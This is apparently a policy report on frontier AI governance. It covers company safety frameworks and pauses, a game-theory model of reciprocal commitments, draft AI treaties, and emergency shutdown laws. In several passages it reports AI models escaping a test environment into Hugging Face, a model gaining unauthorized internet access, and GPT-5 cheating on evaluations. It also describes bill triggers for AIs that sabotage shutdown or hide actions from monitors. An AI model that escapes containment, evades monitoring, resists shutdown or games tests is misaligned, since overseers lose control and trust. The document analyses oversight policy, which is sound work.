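In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower development but describes stopping or pausing it as "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the essay but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. He favours pausing AI research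 as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If he is right about the time needed, the six-week delay does very little to reduce the danger directly. But a leading developer announced it although no rule required a delay, which is some evidence against the view that competition makes every unilateral delay impossible.

### OpenAI's ratings and pauses

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates how dangerous a model's abilities are. In the April 2025 version, a "High" rating requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" rating also requires them during development. That version let OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic adopted a similar argument ten months later.

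OpenAI rated GPT-5.5's cyber ability "High" in April 2026 and later rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical". On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported results that support the higher rating. Both Astra models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The network was well protected and had no planted weaknesses. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never broken into it. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was actively defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the test did not measure what an ordinary customer could get the models to do.

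OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the more burdensome rating, and an independent tester agreed with it, which is good evidence that the rating part of the framework worked. OpenAI still released the model. Whether the release was consistent with the framework depends on how well the safeguards work, which a test without safeguards cannot measure.

The two pauses had less to do with ratings. On 18 August, four weeks after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Axios reported the pause together with OpenAI's plan to rewrite its safety rules. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the intrusion led to the pause.

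The cause of the second pause is clearer. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI explains that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The event was unplanned, and the company responded much as a good if-then commitment would have required, by stopping, changing its controls and then resuming.

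Those controls are now stricter. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes on sale. It must support its decisions with safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough.

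These measures protect against dangers inside the company. But OpenAI strengthened its containment after a model had got out, twice in one summer. If OpenAI had set a tripwire in 2025 for unauthorized internet access, with these controls as the required response, it could have prepared them before the July intrusion.

Google DeepMind is harder to judge, because the thresholds in its first framework are so vague that it can argue it has kept its promises. Google did take part in a pilot assessment by METR in early 2026, alongside Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk of AI agents used inside these companies acting against their developers' wishes.

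### What outside reviewers could check

METR's reviews are among the most detailed outside checks on these policies. They assess how dangerous the models are and how well the company has argued its case, but they do not score companies on whether they kept their promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored companies on their written policies, so a company could score well by promising a great deal, even if it then did little of it.

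Reviewers have sometimes disagreed with the company. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) later published an updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to change the public report. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic's staff reported mainly to their own board, so such public disagreement is an improvement that came with version 3.0.

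Anthropic still controls much of what reviewers can publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had far more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

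That worry is legitimate, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help others do the same. But the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR on the threshold that matters most. METR could at least state its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, which makes it harder for Anthropic to hide an unwelcome finding completely.

OpenAI also let METR examine GPT-5 before its release in 2025. METR used AI to review the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, but judged the model unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says these answers increased METR's confidence, but warns that the approach will need considerable work as models improve.

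Anthropic's policy calls for a third party to check directly, about once a year, whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover whether the results were safe. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could continue developing a model it considered dangerous and still pass the review, provided it had written the report and obtained the right approvals.

### Why safeguards lasted longer than the promise to pause

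Testing and safeguards cost money, but they also help a company sell its product. Anthropic could keep offering its models in 2025 because it had built the level-3 protections, and a large customer may prefer a supplier that can show it has tested its models. A pause offers a company much less in return. It delays the company's income and may do little for everyone else if a competitor continues.

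The goals that Anthropic has met under its new policy fit this pattern. For example, it promised to build an internal system that would find ways around its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished the system on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of succeeding, so the target was probably not trivial, but it was one that the company thought it could reach without stopping its other work.

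Ambiguous test results may be enough to justify adding a classifier, but they make a weaker case for a long pause. The known pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 lasted from 11 days to at least six weeks. They are evidence that these companies will accept short delays, but nobody has tested whether either would accept a delay of several years.

Companies have kept publishing their frameworks partly because some laws now require it. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. A company covered by these rules can still weaken its thresholds, but it has to do so publicly. No comparable law required Anthropic to keep its promise to pause, and its board could approve changing that promise.

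## Agreements drafted in advance and promises that depend on others

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because it feared a less careful competitor would carry on. A reciprocal commitment, which binds only if other named parties verifiably do the same, would not have exposed it to that risk. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks what AI companies have promised, recommends such commitments for measures that would be good if every leading developer took them but burdensome and ineffective if only one did. Governments can also prepare to cooperate by drafting an agreement before they are willing to sign it.

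### A game with two players

Suppose two AI developers or two states, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. The table shows how much each values the possible outcomes, with A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains by racing, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. The same is true for B. So both race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they could have had.

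Now suppose each of them can sign a promise to restrain only if the other verifiably does. Assume that verification is perfect and immediate, and that anyone who refuses to sign will race. If B signs, A gets 3 by signing too but only 1 by refusing, since B sees A racing and races as well. If B refuses, A gets 1 either way. Signing is therefore never worse for A than refusing, and is better by 2 when B signs.

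The exception would be if B restrained itself unconditionally, because A could then refuse to sign, race and get a payoff of 4. An unconditional promise to stop can therefore weaken a competitor's reason to sign any agreement.

### Where the promise fails

The result depends heavily on verification. Suppose B signs and then races in secret, and A has a chance v of catching it in time to race too. B gets 1 if A catches it and 4 if not, an average of 4 − 3v. Keeping the promise gives B 3, so B does better by cheating if v is below one third. If A cannot check, it should expect B to cheat. A would then get 0 by keeping its own promise, less than the 1 it would get by refusing to sign.

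The required chance of detection, v, rises with the size of the prize. It must exceed one in three if the lone racer expects 4, but 7/9, or about 78 per cent, if the racer expects 10.

Slow detection has a similar effect. If the race lasts two years and B collects the lone racer's payoff until A finds out, A must detect the cheating within 16 months to make it unprofitable. With the prize of 10, A has a little over five months. These deadlines are generous because they assume that B's head start disappears as soon as A resumes racing.

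Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can limit frontier development in ways that others can verify and audit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make verification much harder. It also notes that effective verification methods have helped bring about past agreements. In the game, a better method raises v before anybody signs, so it is worth developing even while neither side wants a deal.

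*Treaty-Following AI* explores another approach, in which AI agents themselves would follow the text of a treaty. That could make some breaches harder, but each side would still need to check that the other's agents followed it.

The promise also does not bind parties outside the deal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. That could still be long enough to build some governance capacity.

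Finally, everyone may wait for someone else to sign. A gains nothing by signing if B refuses, so a situation where nobody signs can last. Suppose that signing takes 0.1 off A's payoff whatever B does, perhaps because A has to prepare its sites for inspectors. A should still sign if it sees more than a 5 per cent chance that B will, since the possible gain is 2. In this simple game, A could also sign first, because B would then do best to follow. In real negotiations, the last important party to join can demand concessions from the others, which gives each party a reason to hold back that the game leaves out.

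### Entry-into-force thresholds

Treaties reduce the risk of committing first by setting an entry-into-force threshold. The treaty binds nobody until enough states, or certain named states, have ratified it. An early member can therefore commit without having to restrain itself alone.

Negotiators can set the threshold for a treaty to take effect too high. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by all 44 listed states with nuclear technology. Several, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, so after 30 years it is still not in force. The Paris Agreement on climate change needed only 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of emissions, and it took effect in less than a year. Letting each country set its own target also helped, because it made the duties lighter.

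A simple count of states would be a poor threshold for bringing an AI treaty into force, because 50 countries with no leading AI developer could meet it and the treaty would restrain nobody. A threshold based on share of the world's advanced computing power would be closer to the Paris model. But if the United States or China could meet that threshold without the other, the treaty would restrain one of them while its main rival raced ahead.

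### Anthropic's clauses on competitors

One of the conditional delays in Anthropic's current policy is close to a reciprocal commitment, because it applies only if the company has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have contained catastrophic risk. One careless leading competitor can therefore keep the delay from applying, much as any one of the 44 states can block the test-ban treaty.

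The clause is also hard to verify. Anthropic judges the evidence itself and concedes that in many cases it will not know enough to tell whether the condition is met. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. Until they do, a competitor cannot be sure what would count as sufficient proof. If two companies adopted the same clause, they could both hold back or both race ahead without breaking it.

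Another clause applies when even a single competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make "a significant effort" to match it, though it will not necessarily delay. This could spread cheap safeguards through the industry, but it does not help bring about a pause, which is expensive for everyone.

### Agreements kept ready

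Chatham House recommends that governments prepare "off-the-shelf" agreements, because officials in a crisis have little time and should not have to negotiate from nothing. Its proposals have five main parts:

- A fixed core: states settle the scope, main obligations, wording and means of implementation in advance, and agree in general terms on how to manage compliance.
- Modular parts: they can choose components to suit the sector, actors and institutions involved in the crisis, and amend them later.
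- Existing enforcement: they use bodies and procedures that already work, alone or alongside new ones.
- Red lines: they agree beforehand which risks are unacceptable, so that crossing a line activates a set response. Evidence that AI had helped to design a biological weapon might, for example, set off threat reporting.
- Back-channels: senior officials have private lines of communication, like the Cold War hotline, for use when public talks are too slow.

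Some of this preparation does not need a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. United Nations offices could write their own procedures for cross-border incidents.

Chatham House suggests treating consensus on a text, formal agreement and implementation as separate steps. This makes drafting easier, since a state can help write a text without accepting it. But it would also postpone difficult questions about enforcement, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments approve the agreement, during or after the crisis. The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement shows how long such questions can delay a treaty.

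Chatham House's main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, to the Montreal Protocol. It says a US-led draft was complete years before governments were ready, and that this sped up agreement. The history of the negotiations only partly supports that. Early drafts did exist, since island states proposed an amendment in 2009 and the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed their own the same year. But agreement still took seven years. By 2015 governments had four competing proposals, and the final text gave different groups of countries different timetables.

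HFCs also do very little harm to the ozone layer. Governments wanted to limit them because they warm the climate, and no sudden disaster prompted the agreement. So Kigali is good evidence that an existing treaty can take on a related problem, but weak evidence about how useful a draft is in an emergency. The IAEA guidelines that were ready before Chernobyl are better evidence about that.

### Two drafts for AI

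Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have written a full treaty to prevent artificial superintelligence. It sets limits by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty", which would allow development to continue unless public testers found the risk unacceptable. The paper lists provisions that lawyers would still have to turn into a treaty.

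| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No danger finding needed; limits apply once the treaty is in force | Training above a compute threshold brings audits; a finding of unacceptable risk brings a pause |
| Main duties | No training above 10^24 operations; approval and monitoring above 10^22; limits on research | Audits of models, security and management |
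| Verification | Chip tracking, inspectors at data centres, national intelligence, whistleblowers | Cloud companies' reports, customs and financial data, remote monitoring, inspections |
| Who decides | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China | Public AI safety institutes, with each state enforcing their findings |

MIRI's limit is very strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit. To keep developers from training in secret, the draft would also ban anyone from holding more than 16 top-end AI chips (together worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site.

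A member that suspected another could ask for an inspection, and the suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites unless the Council's rules exclude a state under suspicion from the decision. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run independent verification and giving them all the information that the treaty's technical body collects. That would help detect cheating, though intelligence agencies cannot see everything that inspectors could.

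The draft also authorizes members to take action against anyone who tries to build superintelligence, from sanctions and sabotage to, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that members need not take part, as long as they "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against such development outside the treaty. These powers address development by outsiders, but they could start a war if a state acted on bad intelligence.

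Scholefield and colleagues' treaty is closer to an if-then commitment, and its weak point is the test for unacceptable risk. They say that safety institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose such a risk, but also that states should pause a model if the institutes determine that it does. These rules lead to different outcomes when the evidence is unclear, as it was for months at Anthropic, so the treaty would need to specify who has the burden of proof.

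National institutes may also be able to run the most sensitive tests only on their own country's models. China would then have to trust an American institute's verdict on American models, and vice versa. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could inspect sites to reduce suspicion. Such a body could run the tests for the same reason.

Neither proposal is likely to supply the final wording of a treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of MIRI's text that accompanies a book, acknowledges that its writers are not policymakers and do not know international law well. The drafts are more useful for exposing problems, such as the consensus rule, while there is still time to fix them.

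### Getting out again

States may be more willing to sign if they can see how the restrictions would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found that none set out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mainly cover one state that wants to leave early. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits.

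He also recommends that a state give four months' notice before it leaves. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members could respond if an outsider began building one. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must also surrender its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. A state that expected to lose its chips might never join, or might cheat instead of leaving. With a short notice period and no such condition, a state could leave and resume racing within months. Four months seems too short if the other members would need longer to rebuild their defences.

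Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips. *AI 2040*, a plan by Larsen, Dean and colleagues for delaying superintelligence until 2040, includes a similar regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". Such a regime would make leaving the agreement much less attractive, but it would also give a hacker or a reckless leader a way to destroy another country's AI industry.

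### Whether a draft would still fit

A draft agreement can go out of date before it takes effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, they would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years. A training run of 10^22 operations, which MIRI's draft would allow without approval, could then reach the ability that once required 10^24, the level at which the draft's ban begins. If efficiency improved ninefold a year, this would take only about two years. The draft would slow such progress by restricting research, but only once it was in force.

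Negotiators can put numbers such as compute thresholds in an annex and update them without reopening the main text. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals to review compute thresholds every year, or even every couple of months. Governments would need to pay a small staff to keep the draft current until it is used. Updating the numbers will not be enough if the method itself stops working. MIRI's draft relies on advanced AI needing many specialized chips, so its inspectors would be watching the wrong equipment if ordinary computers became sufficient.

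The draft may also fit the wrong crisis. Limits on new training would not stop a terrorist from using an AI model that anyone could already download. Scher and colleagues accept that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would also have to control how people use it, which would be more invasive. Chatham House's modules are a sensible answer. A text could have separate parts on training, access to existing models, DNA synthesis and incident reporting, and governments could activate the ones they needed. But each extra part gives negotiators more to disagree about, so it would be better to start with the parts that are useful in several kinds of crisis, such as reporting and inspection.

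### Whether rivals would negotiate

*The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026), a newspaper column, argues that past arms control succeeded only between equals and that Washington now wants a two-year lead before it talks to Beijing. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months. The claim about equals is too strong, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and recognizes only five of them as nuclear-weapon states. But the game does explain why the side in the lead might refuse an agreement, since A has no reason to sign if it is so far ahead that it values an open race at more than 3.

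Miotti (2026) replies in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. On this view, the lone racer in the game doesn't really get a 4, because the winner might die too. How much this changes the payoff depends on the size of the risk and how bad leaders think extinction would be.

Suppose B shows restraint, and A's racing has a probability p of killing everyone. If A counts extinction as 0, no worse than losing the race, then racing is worth 4(1 − p), and restraint is better only when p is above 25 per cent. If A counts extinction as −10, racing is worth 4 − 14p, and restraint is better when p is above about 7 per cent. Many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, according to Scher and colleagues. Two leaders who accept that figure could still make opposite choices.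 Even a leader who would not race alone might race if they suspected that the other side had already begun, so verification would still matter.

Miotti's argument is therefore sound for leaders who share his view of the danger, but few seem to yet. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still write in the July 2026 version of MIRI's paper that the political will for their treaty does not exist. In September, world leaders at the UN called for reining in the race to superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, in *Statement*).

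States can take some practical steps without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. MIRI's proposed path to its treaty begins with a joint US–Chinese declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then set up secure lines between senior officials, tell each other about their largest data centres and give notice of major training runs. Negotiating limits and testing ways to verify them would come later. A government that dismisses the risk of extinction could still want a hotline to find out whether an AI-driven attack was deliberate. The early steps would also give each side some practice at checking the other's claims, which reciprocal commitments require.

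## Laws and emergency powers that take effect on a trigger

A legislature can prepare for an AI emergency on its own, whereas a treaty needs at least two willing governments. Before an emergency, it can pass a law that creates a power or duty and specifies a trigger, the condition that brings that power or duty into force. If a new law takes 24 months, as *Transformer* assumed, passing it beforehand removes those months from the lead time. Officials still need the staff and information to use the power.

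Drafting early also gives legislators less reason to favour or punish anyone, because they don't yet know which company or president the law will affect. But they have to guess what the emergency will look like.

### What the law has to settle

An emergency law should answer seven questions:

- Trigger: what has to happen before anyone may use the power?
- Evidence: how sure must officials be, and how will they find out?
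- Decision: who determines that the trigger has occurred?
- Orders: what may that person demand, and from whom?
- Execution: how does the company carry out the order, and who checks?
- Review: who can overturn the order, and how quickly?
- Expiry: when does the order lapse unless somebody renews it?

A trigger can be a measurement, such as ten deaths, or a judgement, such as "serious and immediate danger". Officials can usually agree on whether ten people have died, but by then the harm has happened. A judgement lets them act earlier, though a timid official may wait too long and a hostile one may use the power against a company for political reasons. A legislature can reduce both problems by requiring stronger evidence for more drastic orders. One suspicious event might be enough to make a company preserve its records, while a shutdown would require evidence of serious danger.

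The answers also have to fit together. If a shutdown lapses after 30 days but a court needs six months to hear an appeal, the court's review comes too late to help the company much.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) answers most of these questions, though not always well. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The intrusion may explain that timing, but it can hardly explain the bill's contents, because the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the intrusion public.

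The bill would apply to a company if its AI system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices, and if the company offered the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company would need the technical ability to stop the system from running, cut off its users, suspend a single account or shut the system down. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

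The trigger is a "covered incident", which can be any of four things, as long as it happens outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
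- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second of these requires harm. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the bill's text would also cover an AI agent that once hid a harmless shortcut from its monitor. Such incidents could be common. The main limit on the government's response is that an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

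In another respect the trigger is narrow, because the Homeland Security Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred". A test showing that a model could help a novice build a weapon would not be enough. An if-then commitment, by contrast, takes effect when testers find a dangerous capability.

The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The bill sets no standard of proof. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify this, for example by inspecting the site.

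The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order, so a mistaken shutdown could last for months unless the court suspended it. Congress could correct this by making each order lapse after, say, 14 days unless the Secretary renewed it with new evidence.

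A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The smallest company under the bill would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the maximum fine would ruin it. A company earning $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, could pay the maximum and keep more than half of its revenue. For a company that size, the Attorney General's power to seek a court order would probably matter more than the fine.

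The bill might not have covered the July intrusion. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the intrusion began inside a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The test arguably ended when the models escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without requiring a controlled environment. CISA could revise by rule which companies and systems the law covers, but the bill does not give it the same power over the definition of an incident.

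The revenue test creates another gap. Read literally, it would exempt a model released in March 2027 until at least January 2028, because the model would have had no revenue in the previous calendar year. CISA could fix that by issuing a rule.

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress does not, he will have to reintroduce it, though he will have more influence because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November.

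### California's recommendations

In 2024, California Governor Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill that would have required a kill switch. He revived the idea in September 2026 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave a state agency two months to assess four changes to the law: placing independent reviewers inside AI laboratories, having outsiders verify companies' safety documents, requiring a kill switch, and widening the definition of a reportable incident.

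*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations released on 18 November. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

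CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. This makes false alarms less likely, because the company, which knows its system best, gets the first chance to act. It also delays a shutdown, since officials must first ask the company to act and establish that it has refused, and even a few hours could matter if a model were copying itself onto other computers.

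California's tests would cover models still in training or development, so they might have covered the models involved in the July escape. The cap on self-improvement would be harder to apply, because Anthropic and METR struggled to tell whether AI had doubled the pace of progress even with detailed internal data. A state agency would need access to similar data.

All of this still needs legislation. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue it quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

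A day after California's release, three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act that would let the government stop models posing a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that neither this phrase nor California's "emergency" specifies what evidence would be enough to act. That is a fair criticism of an outline, and legislators can still specify the evidence when they write the bills.

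### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks. It would normally begin by demanding documents from the developer. If these are insufficient, or if a powerful model may pose a risk on a European scale, the Commission's AI Office can test the model after consulting a board of member states. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such a test by issuing a formal alert.

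If the test raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a Europe-wide risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. Where necessary, it can also restrict the model's sale or have the developer withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

The Commission could in principle act before a model causes deaths or damage. But each step takes time, as its slow progress with OpenAI and Anthropic shows. The process is better suited to a fault that a company can correct over several weeks than to a model that is already escaping. Withdrawing a model from the market also may not stop its developer from using it internally.

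The table compares the three sets of powers.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident outside testing | An emergency that the company refuses to contain | A breach of the rules, or serious concern about a Europe-wide risk |
| Evidence | A finding that an incident has occurred | Not in the governor's summary | Documents and the AI Office's tests |
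| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary | The state | European Commission |
| Orders | Anything from suspending one account to full shutdown | Shutdown, or a cap on self-improvement | Risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Execution | Company acts, CISA checks | Company follows verified containment procedures | Company acts, Commission can fine it |
| Review | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court | Not in the governor's summary | EU Court of Justice |
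| Expiry | None | Not in the governor's summary | No fixed date |
| Status | In committee | Needs legislation | In force |

### Laws that require companies to report incidents

Officials cannot use an emergency power if they do not know there is an emergency. Several laws therefore require developers to report serious incidents:

- California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline falls to 24 hours if somebody faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
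- New York's RAISE Act has a 72-hour deadline. Its governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- Illinois's SB 315 passed the legislature in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Under the state's default rule, a law passed that month takes effect the following January.
- The EU's Code of Practice gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties.

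Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 is known to have been in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and it probably did not require a report. Under SB 53, a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The intrusion did not kill or injure anyone, and nothing suggests damage on that scale.

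The closest fit is a provision on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. It applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI had been prompting its models to attempt advanced attacks, so it could have argued that the exception for tests applied. Newsom's September order called for a definition "covering recently reported incidents", which supports the view that the law missed such cases.

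New York's law also focuses on catastrophic risk and might have missed the intrusion even if it had been in force. Legislators seem to have set these reporting thresholds too high, at a level better suited to ordering a shutdown. An unnecessary report is a small burden, and a near miss can be the best warning officials get. Newsom's office counts "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses elsewhere, few enough that even a small agency could have read a report on each.

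SB 53 provides a way to correct its thresholds. California's technology department must recommend updates every year (Governor of California, 2025). This is useful because AI develops quickly, though the legislature still has to adopt the changes.

Congress could also weaken the state laws. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on incident reporting, audits and risk transparency. In November Trahan's office published a revised outline that would replace weaker state laws and keep more protective ones. The outline would also widen incident reporting to cover deception by models and add civil penalties for near misses, according to Bureau of AI. If companies could be fined for having a near miss, they would have a reason to hide it, so it would be safer to penalize only the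 failure to report.

### Emergency planning in the United States and China

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how well the US government could detect and respond to three imagined emergencies. In the first, an AI system that speeds up AI research escapes human control. In the second, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights. In the third, users of a public model get around its safeguards to develop biological weapons.

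In the loss-of-control scenario, a developer already has a model that makes research two to three times faster, and its next model seems to make it ten times faster. The safety team fears that the new model will soon be able to hack its way out of the company's secure systems. Some employees are worried but do not know which official to call. The scenario now reads partly like a forecast, because in July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked their way out of a test environment. Unlike the AI in the scenario, they had not been speeding up research uncontrollably.

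Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations, including that the government regularly interview developers' staff, run a hotline with AI specialists, place inspectors inside companies and create an emergency unit. They also recommended that it write plans with explicit triggers, rehearse them, and decide in advance which agency does what.

Since then, SB 53 has given protection to employees who report serious dangers, and the White House Accord may also improve detection. But by early December Congress had enacted none of the proposed emergency powers, so the government still has to use laws written for other purposes, such as export controls.

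China can extend its general emergency system to AI. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. A national plan from February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September sort incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity.

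*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding companies' if-then commitments to this system. Writing the commitments would be part of the preparedness phase, and regularly testing the models would be part of the monitoring phase. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make both the tests and the policies mandatory. They compare these measures to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes, which only limit the losses.

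An advantage of the proposal is that officials already know the system and have used it for natural disasters, accidents and disease outbreaks. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that current Chinese rules on AI mostly deal with content and ordinary security problems. Companies' policies could help officials learn earlier that a model was dangerous, but officials would still need the authority to stop it.

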